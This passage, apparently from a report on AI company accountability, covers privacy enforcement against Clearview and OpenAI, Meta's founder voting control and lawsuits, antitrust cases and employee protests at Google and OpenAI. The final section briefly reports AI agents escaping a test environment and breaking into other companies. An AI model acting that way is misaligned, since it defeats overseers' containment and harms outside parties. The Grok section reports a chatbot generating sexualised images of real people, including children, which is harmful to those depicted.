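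All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them. Objectors later complained that the deal turned victims into shareholders, whose payment would grow with the invasion of privacy they had sued over. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not consider this complaint a reason to reject the deal (*In re Clearview AI*, 2026). The objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and the court left the wider debate over facial recognition to legislators. It also accepted the lack of new limits on the business, because winning them would almost certainly have required a trial, which might have exhausted Clearview's assets before the company paid anyone.

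The court nevertheless threw out the settlement's approval on 13 July 2026 because of how the settlement divided the money. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the fund, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody had negotiated solely for the people receiving one share. The case went back to the trial court, so the class action has not yet paid its members anything. The limits on sales remain the main gain from US litigation.

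### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The regulator gave four grounds:

- OpenAI had not told people how it used their data.
- It had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train its models.
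- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people.
- Nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, but it promptly blocked ChatGPT in Italy and opened talks. In April the Garante set conditions for restoring the service, which returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data in training and given people in Europe a form for objecting to that use. New Italian users had to give their date of birth, and returning ones had to confirm they were adults or had a parent's permission. OpenAI also offered to delete false information about people, saying it could not yet correct it.

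The changes closely match the regulator's conditions, which is good evidence that the order caused them, but they were modest. OpenAI did not have to retrain its models or remove Italians' data from them, and the Garante let it claim a "legitimate interest" in training on personal data while the investigation continued.

The Garante ended its investigation with a decision on 2 November 2024, which it announced that December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had failed to be open with users. It also faulted the company for not reporting the March 2023 breach to the regulator.

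The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, cancelling the fine and the campaign. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in early 2024, after the conduct at issue but before the Garante's decision, so the lead belonged to Ireland's regulator. The rule spares companies separate investigations in 27 countries, but it allows a company to change its regulator partway through a case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as exposing a structural weakness in European enforcement.

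Because Clearview has no EU establishment, every national regulator could fine it, but none could collect. OpenAI now has a European subsidiary, which makes penalties easier to enforce but also ended the Italian regulator's authority over the case. The emergency order got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within four weeks, while the fine took twenty months of investigation and was not upheld in court.

### What a company would lose by leaving

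Neither company had an EU establishment in the spring of 2023, so that alone cannot explain why Clearview ignored its orders. Pi and colleagues also point to Clearview's lack of European assets. It probably mattered more that OpenAI wanted Europeans as customers, while Clearview needed only their photographs, which it could collect from New York. A regulator's power over a foreign company seems to grow with what the company would lose by leaving the regulator's market.

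Current revenue is a poor measure of that loss. OpenAI complained that the €15 million fine was nearly twenty times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of under €1 million, an amount it could easily have given up. But other European regulators were watching, and in April 2023 they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. A company that left Italy risked having to leave a much larger market just as its product was taking off.

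Whether a company complies also depends on how hard the order is to obey, which complicates the comparison. OpenAI had to write notices, build a form and ask people their age. Clearview would have had to find and delete the faces of Europeans in a database whose value depends on its size, often without knowing where the people in the pictures lived. If the Garante had insisted on a new model trained without Italians' data, OpenAI might have kept ChatGPT out of Italy.

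Clearview's conduct within the United States, where it has government customers to keep, supports the explanation. The Seventh Circuit noted that when states passed new biometric privacy laws, the company extended its opt-out programme to them or stopped doing business there, as the laws required. It adapted in California and Virginia, among other states.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from X's owner, xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted sexualised pictures of women, and of some children, in public replies. X had users, advertisers or offices in the countries that objected, and it could restrict one image feature without giving up its main business. Regulators should therefore have found it much easier to get X to change than Clearview.

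| Authority | Action in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| India's technology ministry | Gave X 72 hours on 2 January to report what it had done |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened a formal investigation on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded that xAI stop two days later |
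| European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents, then opened a formal case on 26 January |
| French prosecutors | Searched X's Paris office on 3 February |
| UK and Irish privacy regulators | Opened investigations on 3 and 17 February |

The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, because its powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were not due to begin until August.

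X told India that it had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted some 600 accounts. On 9 January it limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, a step the British government called insulting to victims. On 14 January it announced that no user, paying or not, could edit photographs of real people on X to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

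X announced its main restrictions two days after Ofcom opened a formal case and before the Commission did, so it was responding to what regulators might do rather than to a final ruling. The country-by-country block is the clearest evidence that local law mattered. The general ban on editing went further than any one country could require, and pressure also came from outside these regulators. Victims had spoken out, US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and California could act against xAI at home. All this happened within two weeks, so nobody outside the company can say which threat was decisive.

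It was also unclear from the announcement whether the restrictions worked. Journalists who tested Grok after the January changes could still get it to produce sexualised pictures of people, even when they told it the people had not consented.

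## Meta: a founder with most of the votes

Regulators can threaten a company's business, but shareholders normally choose who runs it, through the directors they elect. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops its own AI models, Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Zuckerberg, the company's founder, chairman and chief executive, owned 13.4 per cent of it in October 2026 and held about 60.6 per cent of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*.

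### Ten votes a share

Meta's Class A shares, which anyone can buy, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg owned 99.8 per cent of them in 2023, according to Observer's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Voting Stake Renders Shareholders Powerless* (2023).

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder then has 10f votes and the others have 1 − f, for a total of 1 + 9f.

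Founder's share of the votes = 10f / (1 + 9f)

Suppose the founder holds a fraction f of the shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder has a majority when 10f is greater than 1 − f, which means f is above 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. With 13.5 per cent of the shares, the founder has 135 votes for every 86.5 held by everyone else, or about 61 per cent of the total.

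The other shareholders hold the remaining 39 per cent of the votes. If the founder opposes a proposal and it still gets 20 per cent of all votes, that support all comes from them and amounts to just over half of their votes. A proposal can therefore lose by four to one even though most of the outside votes were in favour.

This calculation assumes that everybody votes. Many outside shareholders don't, which gives the founder even more weight. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, Zuckerberg's shares made up about 69 per cent of the votes for or against a typical shareholder proposal.

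### What the other shareholders voted for

All ten shareholder proposals at that meeting failed, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). In *Meta AGM Results*, the newsletter corpgov estimated how other shareholders voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from the total against each proposal.

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
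|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |

The estimate depends on the assumption that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against every proposal. This is very likely, but outsiders can't confirm it because Meta does not publish results by share class. The fourth proposal in the table would have let them do so.

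The equal-voting proposal has failed every year since 2014. Its supporters claimed 84 per cent of the outside vote in 2024, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the investor network PRI. Outsiders also appear to have rejected John Elkann, a director who had missed more than a quarter of his meetings in 2025. He got an estimated 44.6 per cent of their votes in 2026 but kept his seat.

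Unlike the equal-voting proposal, the AI proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's control, because most outside votes went against them. If his shares had carried one vote each at the 2026 meeting, the equal-voting proposal would have won with about 70 per cent, while the proposal on AI data would have lost with about 27 per cent. His control explains why Meta's share structure survives, but not why investors fail to get reports on AI.

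This may be partly because of who the outsiders are. In 2023, three fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and Fidelity, held about a fifth of the votes that Zuckerberg did not hold. They invest other people's savings in thousands of companies, and large managers have recently backed few proposals on social questions.

Even a majority vote would not have bound Meta. US shareholder proposals are usually requests to the board, because state law gives directors the authority to run the business. In terms of the four steps, a proposal gets a brief hearing and can embarrass the board, but it cannot produce a binding decision.

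### Microsoft, with one vote per share

At Microsoft, every share has one vote and no founder has a controlling stake, but AI proposals have still failed. In December 2024, a proposal for a report on how the company obtained data for AI got a little over a third of the vote, close to the estimated outside support for the data proposal at Meta. A year earlier, a proposal on AI and misinformation got about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the wording and years differ, but it suggests that equal voting at Meta would raise the reported support for AI proposals without making them pass.

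Outside shareholders can win a vote when every share carries the same voting power. In 2021 about 78 per cent of the votes at Microsoft backed a proposal for a report on how well the company dealt with sexual harassment. The board did not have to comply, but it hired a law firm to carry out a review and published the findings the next year. Directors have a reason to respond to a result like that if they need outside votes to keep their seats, which Meta's directors do not.

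### The suit over privacy

Zuckerberg cannot vote down a lawsuit. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

The main example at Meta is shareholder litigation that began in 2018, after news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook had been under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, since 2012. The FTC concluded that the company had broken the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle. The shareholders mainly claimed that Zuckerberg and other directors had failed to make the company obey the order, and that the board had then agreed to an improper settlement to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied both claims.

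The plaintiffs learned far more through litigation than they would have from a shareholder proposal. Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, lets shareholders inspect company records if they have a proper purpose, but three investors had to go to trial to enforce that right. Meta then produced 33,888 pages, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025). In the main case, the plaintiffs questioned 26 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg, and subpoenaed more than thirty other companies and people.

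The trial opened on 16 July 2025. It was the first to test a Caremark claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Under the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 Delaware case, directors can be liable for failing to oversee a company's compliance with the law. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, so courts usually dismiss such claims early.

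The parties settled the next morning, before Zuckerberg testified. The $190 million comes from insurers, not from him or the other directors. It is less than 3 per cent of the $7 billion or more that the plaintiffs originally sought, a figure from Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), and their lawyers could ask for up to 30 per cent of it. Meta also promised to:

- report privacy problems to a board committee every quarter;
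- protect employees who report violations;
- adopt a code of conduct for directors;
- take away Zuckerberg's authority to decide whether a director has a conflict of interest.

The last promise matters most for concentrated control, because directors who depend on the founder to clear their conflicts of interest are poorly placed to oppose him. But the settlement did not reduce his voting power, and no judge ruled on whether he or anyone else had done wrong. The Court of Chancery approved the settlement in April 2026, eight years after the first complaint.

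### A new class of shares without votes

The California State Teachers' Retirement System (CalSTRS), one of the lead plaintiffs in the privacy suit, is now challenging the voting structure more directly. In October 2026 Meta announced a plan to give every shareholder one new nonvoting Class C share for each share they already owned. Meta could then sell more Class C shares to pay for AI without reducing Zuckerberg's control. It expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion that year, most of it for AI.

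The plan would also let Zuckerberg sell more stock without losing control. At present, he would fall below half of the votes after selling about a third of his holding, because Class B shares lose their extra votes when he sells them. Under the plan, he could sell all his Class C shares and still have 60.6 per cent of the votes while owning only 6.7 per cent of the company. Under the ordinary ten-vote formula, a founder who owned 6.7 per cent would have about 42 per cent of the votes.

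In June, Meta's own directors proposed that Zuckerberg's extra votes should end in certain circumstances, such as his death, his departure or a large reduction in his stake. He refused. By September the three directors negotiating with him were discussing resignation as an option, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*. He had also repeatedly raised the possibility of leaving California, where a wealth tax was on the November ballot, and told directors he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale in four days. Under a compromise reached that month, Zuckerberg kept his extra votes but agreed to stay in California for eight years, with some exceptions, and accepted limits on how quickly he could sell most of his new shares.

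Most public companies would need other shareholders to approve a new class of shares. Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve it himself, so the opponents went to court. Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports ten lawsuits, with CalSTRS and PFA, a Danish pension company, as the leading plaintiffs. They say the directors gave in to undue pressure from Zuckerberg. Rutz (2026) reports in *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* that on 4 November the Court of Chancery refused Meta's request for a full trial before the plan took effect and scheduled a hearing in early January on whether to block the plan temporarily.

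Two weeks later Meta promised not to issue the shares until after a trial, which should begin on 19 April 2027. The promise also delays a planned $60 billion share sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. These lawsuits held up a major financing plan within a month, whereas the annual proposals for equal voting have changed nothing in twelve years.

The delay is temporary, and Meta may still win. But Facebook dropped a similar plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. The privacy case also ended just before his testimony. Many lawsuits settle at that point, so the timing may mean little, but it is possible that public cross-examination worries him more than a hostile vote does.

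### Delaware and Texas make such suits harder

 

Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025, after Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, threatened to move their companies elsewhere. In *Who Will Control AI?*, a critical article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, Renta (2025) argues that the change makes it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny for deals that can harm ordinary shareholders. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* reports that the panel that drafted the bill included former judges whose law firms had links to Zuckerberg and Musk. Delaware gets about a quarter of its budget from corporate fees, so it had its own reason to keep companies from leaving.

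The new law protects most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder if a committee of independent directors approves them in good faith, or if most of the other shareholders do. It also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence, and largely limits shareholders to inspecting formal records such as board minutes. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in early 2026.

This makes the Class C negotiations important evidence. Meta could use the directors' talk of resigning to show that the directors bargained hard, while the plaintiffs could use it to show that Zuckerberg left the directors little choice.

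Texas went further in 2025, letting public companies bar derivative suits by anyone with less than 3 per cent of the shares. At Meta, which was worth about $1.5 trillion in May 2026, that would mean about $45 billion of stock, more than almost any pension fund could hold in one company. Meta is still incorporated in Delaware, but SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is a Texas company. Renta argues that the threshold shields insiders from almost all shareholder suits. Supporters of these laws reply that many such suits mainly enrich lawyers, and the fees in the privacy case show why that argument has some appeal.

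### What government agencies obtained

The FTC's 2019 order addressed Zuckerberg's power, but only over privacy. It required an independent privacy committee on the board and made its members hard for him to remove. He also had to certify the company's compliance personally, and a false certification could expose him to penalties. The order lasts twenty years and provides for outside assessments of its implementation. But two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because it did not hold him personally responsible for what had already happened, and in 2023 the agency alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully.

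State attorneys general later obtained more detailed changes. In August 2026 Meta settled with 29 states that had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children. It agreed to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met (Hunton, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms*, 2026). Teenagers in those states will by default have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also give an independent auditor broad access to information and a direct line to the attorneys general (National Law Review, *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, 2026).

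Three months earlier, investors with $800 million of Meta stock had asked the board only to assess whether it could tie executives' pay to child safety. Their proposal got 3.4 per cent of the vote. The states could sue without Zuckerberg's votes, and they had a trial under way.

### Antitrust: Meta won and Google lost

The FTC also tried to break Meta up. It sued in 2020, arguing that the company had protected an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and it wanted Meta to sell both. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The agency had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, but he found that the company now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

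The delay hurt the FTC's case because the market had changed so much since the purchases. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about AI, arguing that antitrust cases take years and deal with one practice at a time. It favours rules set in advance, such as requirements to serve all customers on equal terms.

The government did win against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 he refused. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

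These remedies affect AI products. The ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app as well as search, so Google cannot pay a phone maker to keep rival assistants off its devices. An AI company that builds its own search tool might also qualify for the data. Mehta treated competition from chatbots as a reason for restraint, because chatbots were already threatening Google's position. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

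The ruling may give customers more choice, but it gives nobody outside Google a say in how the company trains or tests Gemini. A forced sale of Instagram would similarly have made Meta smaller without reducing Zuckerberg's share of its votes.

### The Oversight Board

Meta has also set up an Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and reviews complaints about the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts. Its rulings on those posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not, as a founding board member explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. In one case, the board overturned the removal of an anti-scam video posted by the Taiwanese authorities, and Meta reversed its decision.

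For a single post, this can pass all four steps. The board's independence is harder to judge. It now chooses its own members, but Meta chose many of the first ones and remains its only source of funding. The founding member says this has not compromised its decisions, and proposes an industry-wide fund so that the board no longer depends on Meta's money.

The board's remit is a bigger limitation. Meta decides which questions the board can settle, and these do not include which AI models to build or release. When Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board could only criticise the change afterwards, saying the company had acted hastily.

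### Control at Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic

Alphabet, Google's parent, has a share structure like Meta's, plus a third class of shares with no votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held 51.3 per cent of the votes in 2023. Renta gives 90 per cent, which is probably their share of the ten-vote stock. Neither has a majority alone, so they control the company only when they agree.

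SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Before the purchase, Musk held about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes and about 42 per cent of its equity, according to regulatory filings. The purchase and later share issues may have changed both figures, but he clearly controls the company.

Anthropic has no founder with comparable control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a majority of the board, much as OpenAI's non-profit can choose directors through its Class N shares. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can replace directors who neglect its stated public purpose. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trust divides control among more people, but the trustees answer to no outside electorate, and users and regulators have no vote.

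### The case for founder control

Meta's directors credit much of its success to Zuckerberg's leadership and vision. A founder who cannot be dismissed can spend heavily on a project that may take a decade to pay off, while an ordinary chief executive might cut it after two bad quarters. Investors also knew the terms when they bought their shares, and they can evidently pay less for shares with fewer votes. When Google issued non-voting shares in 2014, they traded below its voting shares, and Google paid the holders of the non-voting shares $522 million under a legal settlement.

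This argument also has a public-interest version. A founder with secure control could delay a dangerous AI model even if investors wanted the revenue. Equal voting would transfer power mainly to fund managers, and the 2026 votes give little reason to think they would demand more caution. But the same founder could release the model over the objections of every director and every other shareholder. The public would be relying on one person's judgement, with no dependable way to correct it.

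A time limit would keep some of the benefits. The Council of Institutional Investors, a US association of large investors, recommends ending unequal voting within seven years. If that period had started when Meta went public, it would have ended in 2019. The directors' proposal in 2026 was milder, and would have let Zuckerberg keep his votes as long as he ran the company and held enough stock. He can currently choose who inherits his control after his death, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zuckerberg może decydować o Mecie nawet po śmierci*. A founder's own talent does not justify passing that control to someone else.

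## Employee protest at Google and OpenAI

Rank-and-file employees have no more say in who runs a company than Meta's outside shareholders do. But the company depends on their work, and they often hear of a decision before outsiders do. In 2018 these advantages helped Google's staff end the company's part in a military project. Google later dismissed about 50 employees over another protest. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced out most of the board that was supposed to oversee their chief executive.

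### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply the US Defense Department with AI tools for analysing drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Employees who found out wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also warned that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The warning was credible because rivals were eager to hire machine-learning engineers at the time.

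More than 4,000 people signed, about one in twenty of the parent company's employees, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

Greene pointed out that the contract had always been for 18 months, but she also reportedly said the backlash had been bad for the company (Android Authority, *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash*, 2018). Leaked emails suggested managers had hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year. The protest was therefore probably the main reason Google gave it up. Leaving was also easy, because Google could wait nine months for the contract to end rather than break it.

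A week later Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reports Pichai's statement that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles were narrower than the policy the staff had requested, but they had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

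Nobody outside Google's management could enforce the principles, and on 4 February 2025 the company removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance after six years and eight months. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) criticised the change as a broken promise. Fortune (2025) reported that two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose", despite a protest letter with about a thousand signatures.

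### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI to Israel's government. An internal Google report obtained by The Intercept estimated that a data centre built for Israel could earn $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and other companies.

Employees in a group called No Tech for Apartheid campaigned against the contract. The group said in April 2024 that no executive had responded to its concerns in three years. That month, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, for ten hours. According to a Legal Newsline report on a later court ruling, the Sunnyvale protesters entered the empty office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and taped up a banner telling him to drop the project.

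Google fired around 50 people, according to Axios' *Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024). The company said it had carefully confirmed that each of them took part in disruptive activity, while the protest campaign said some had not directly joined the sit-ins. Quartz reported that Google CEO Sundar Pichai told staff not to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics" at work.

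Wiessner reported in *Ex-Google workers say firings for protesting Israel contract were illegal* that a group of the dismissed workers had complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees who act together over working conditions. It is doubtful whether an objection to a customer counts as a dispute over working conditions. In a separate lawsuit, former employees argued that Google had broken federal civil rights law by punishing them for opposing discrimination against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. In September 2025 a judge let that claim proceed but dismissed some claims under state law, according to HR Dive. Law360 (2025) reported that she thought it was too early to decide whether the workers had lost their legal protection by protesting inside the offices. If the workers win, they can expect compensation or their jobs back, but Google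 can still keep the contract.

Google may not have been free to give up its contract with Israel. An investigation by +972 Magazine and its partners, which The Wire republished, drew on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. According to these documents, the contract forbids Google and Amazon to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. If they cut Israel off, they could face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials had worried that the companies might give in to pressure from employees or shareholders. Google declined to say which demands it had accepted, and said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy still governed the contract.

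The Intercept's documents support much of this account. Google knew before it signed that it would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. A later internal report noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, leaving Google little ability to withdraw.

Microsoft had separate agreements with the Israeli military that apparently contained no such ban. In September 2025 it withdrew some services after journalists revealed that the military was using its cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Protests by Microsoft's own staff may also have contributed to the decision. Intelligence sources said Israel planned to move the material to Amazon.

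The comparison with Maven is imperfect, since a petition and a sit-in are different tactics and Nimbus was worth much more. Google had also changed by 2024. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since shut down internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. Layoffs had also weakened their position.

Contract terms may be the hardest of these obstacles to overcome, because a customer who expects protests can write penalties for withdrawal into the agreement. Employees would then have to object before the company signs, when most of them don't know about the deal.

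### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The non-profit's directors owed their duty to the mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit, and investors could not vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The six directors included chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work at OpenAI.

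- **Friday 17 November.** Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.
- **The weekend.** Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
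- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. Employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
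- **Late on Tuesday 21 November.** The board agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they needed the staff to work for his successor. Microsoft's offer of jobs made a mass departure realistic. Without it, each employee would have had to find a job separately and guess how many colleagues would do the same. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so a team that moved there could have continued much of its work.

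Employees had money at stake as well. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned. Their financial stake doesn't prove that money motivated the signatories, since many of them trusted Altman and the board had given them almost no reason to doubt him. The signatories also accused the directors of saying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

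The letter did better than the Maven petition on each of the four steps except information. The staff got an immediate hearing and a decision that the board carried out within days, but they never learned in detail why the directors had dismissed Altman. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

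Employees can use the threat of leaving to restrain an executive or to protect one. At OpenAI the threat protected Altman because the staff's jobs, shares and loyalties were tied to him, while the directors had a duty to a mission that might have required lower profits. Staff who are paid in shares have some of the same interests as investors. They may still object to a particular military contract, which is a small part of the business, but they have more to lose when a board dismisses a chief executive whom investors trust.

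### Speaking out

An employee who cannot change a decision from inside can tell others about it, but until May 2024 OpenAI made this expensive for those who left. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees would lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and said that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

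Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known of the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed it to do so. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise. The reversal came so quickly that the publicity fairly clearly caused it. OpenAI also gave up little, since by its own account it had never used the power.

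In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
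- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

California wrote some of this into SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026 and also imposes transparency duties. A developer may not punish a protected employee for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

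These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across evidence of such a risk may have to rely on older laws. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law also does not give employees a right to tell the press.

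Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, cover reports to Congress and regulators, and stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. A worker who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Neither chamber had voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

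Whistleblower laws mainly help with the first of the four steps. They can get information to someone with the power to act, but they don't oblige that person to do anything with it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one (Nolan, *More than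 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

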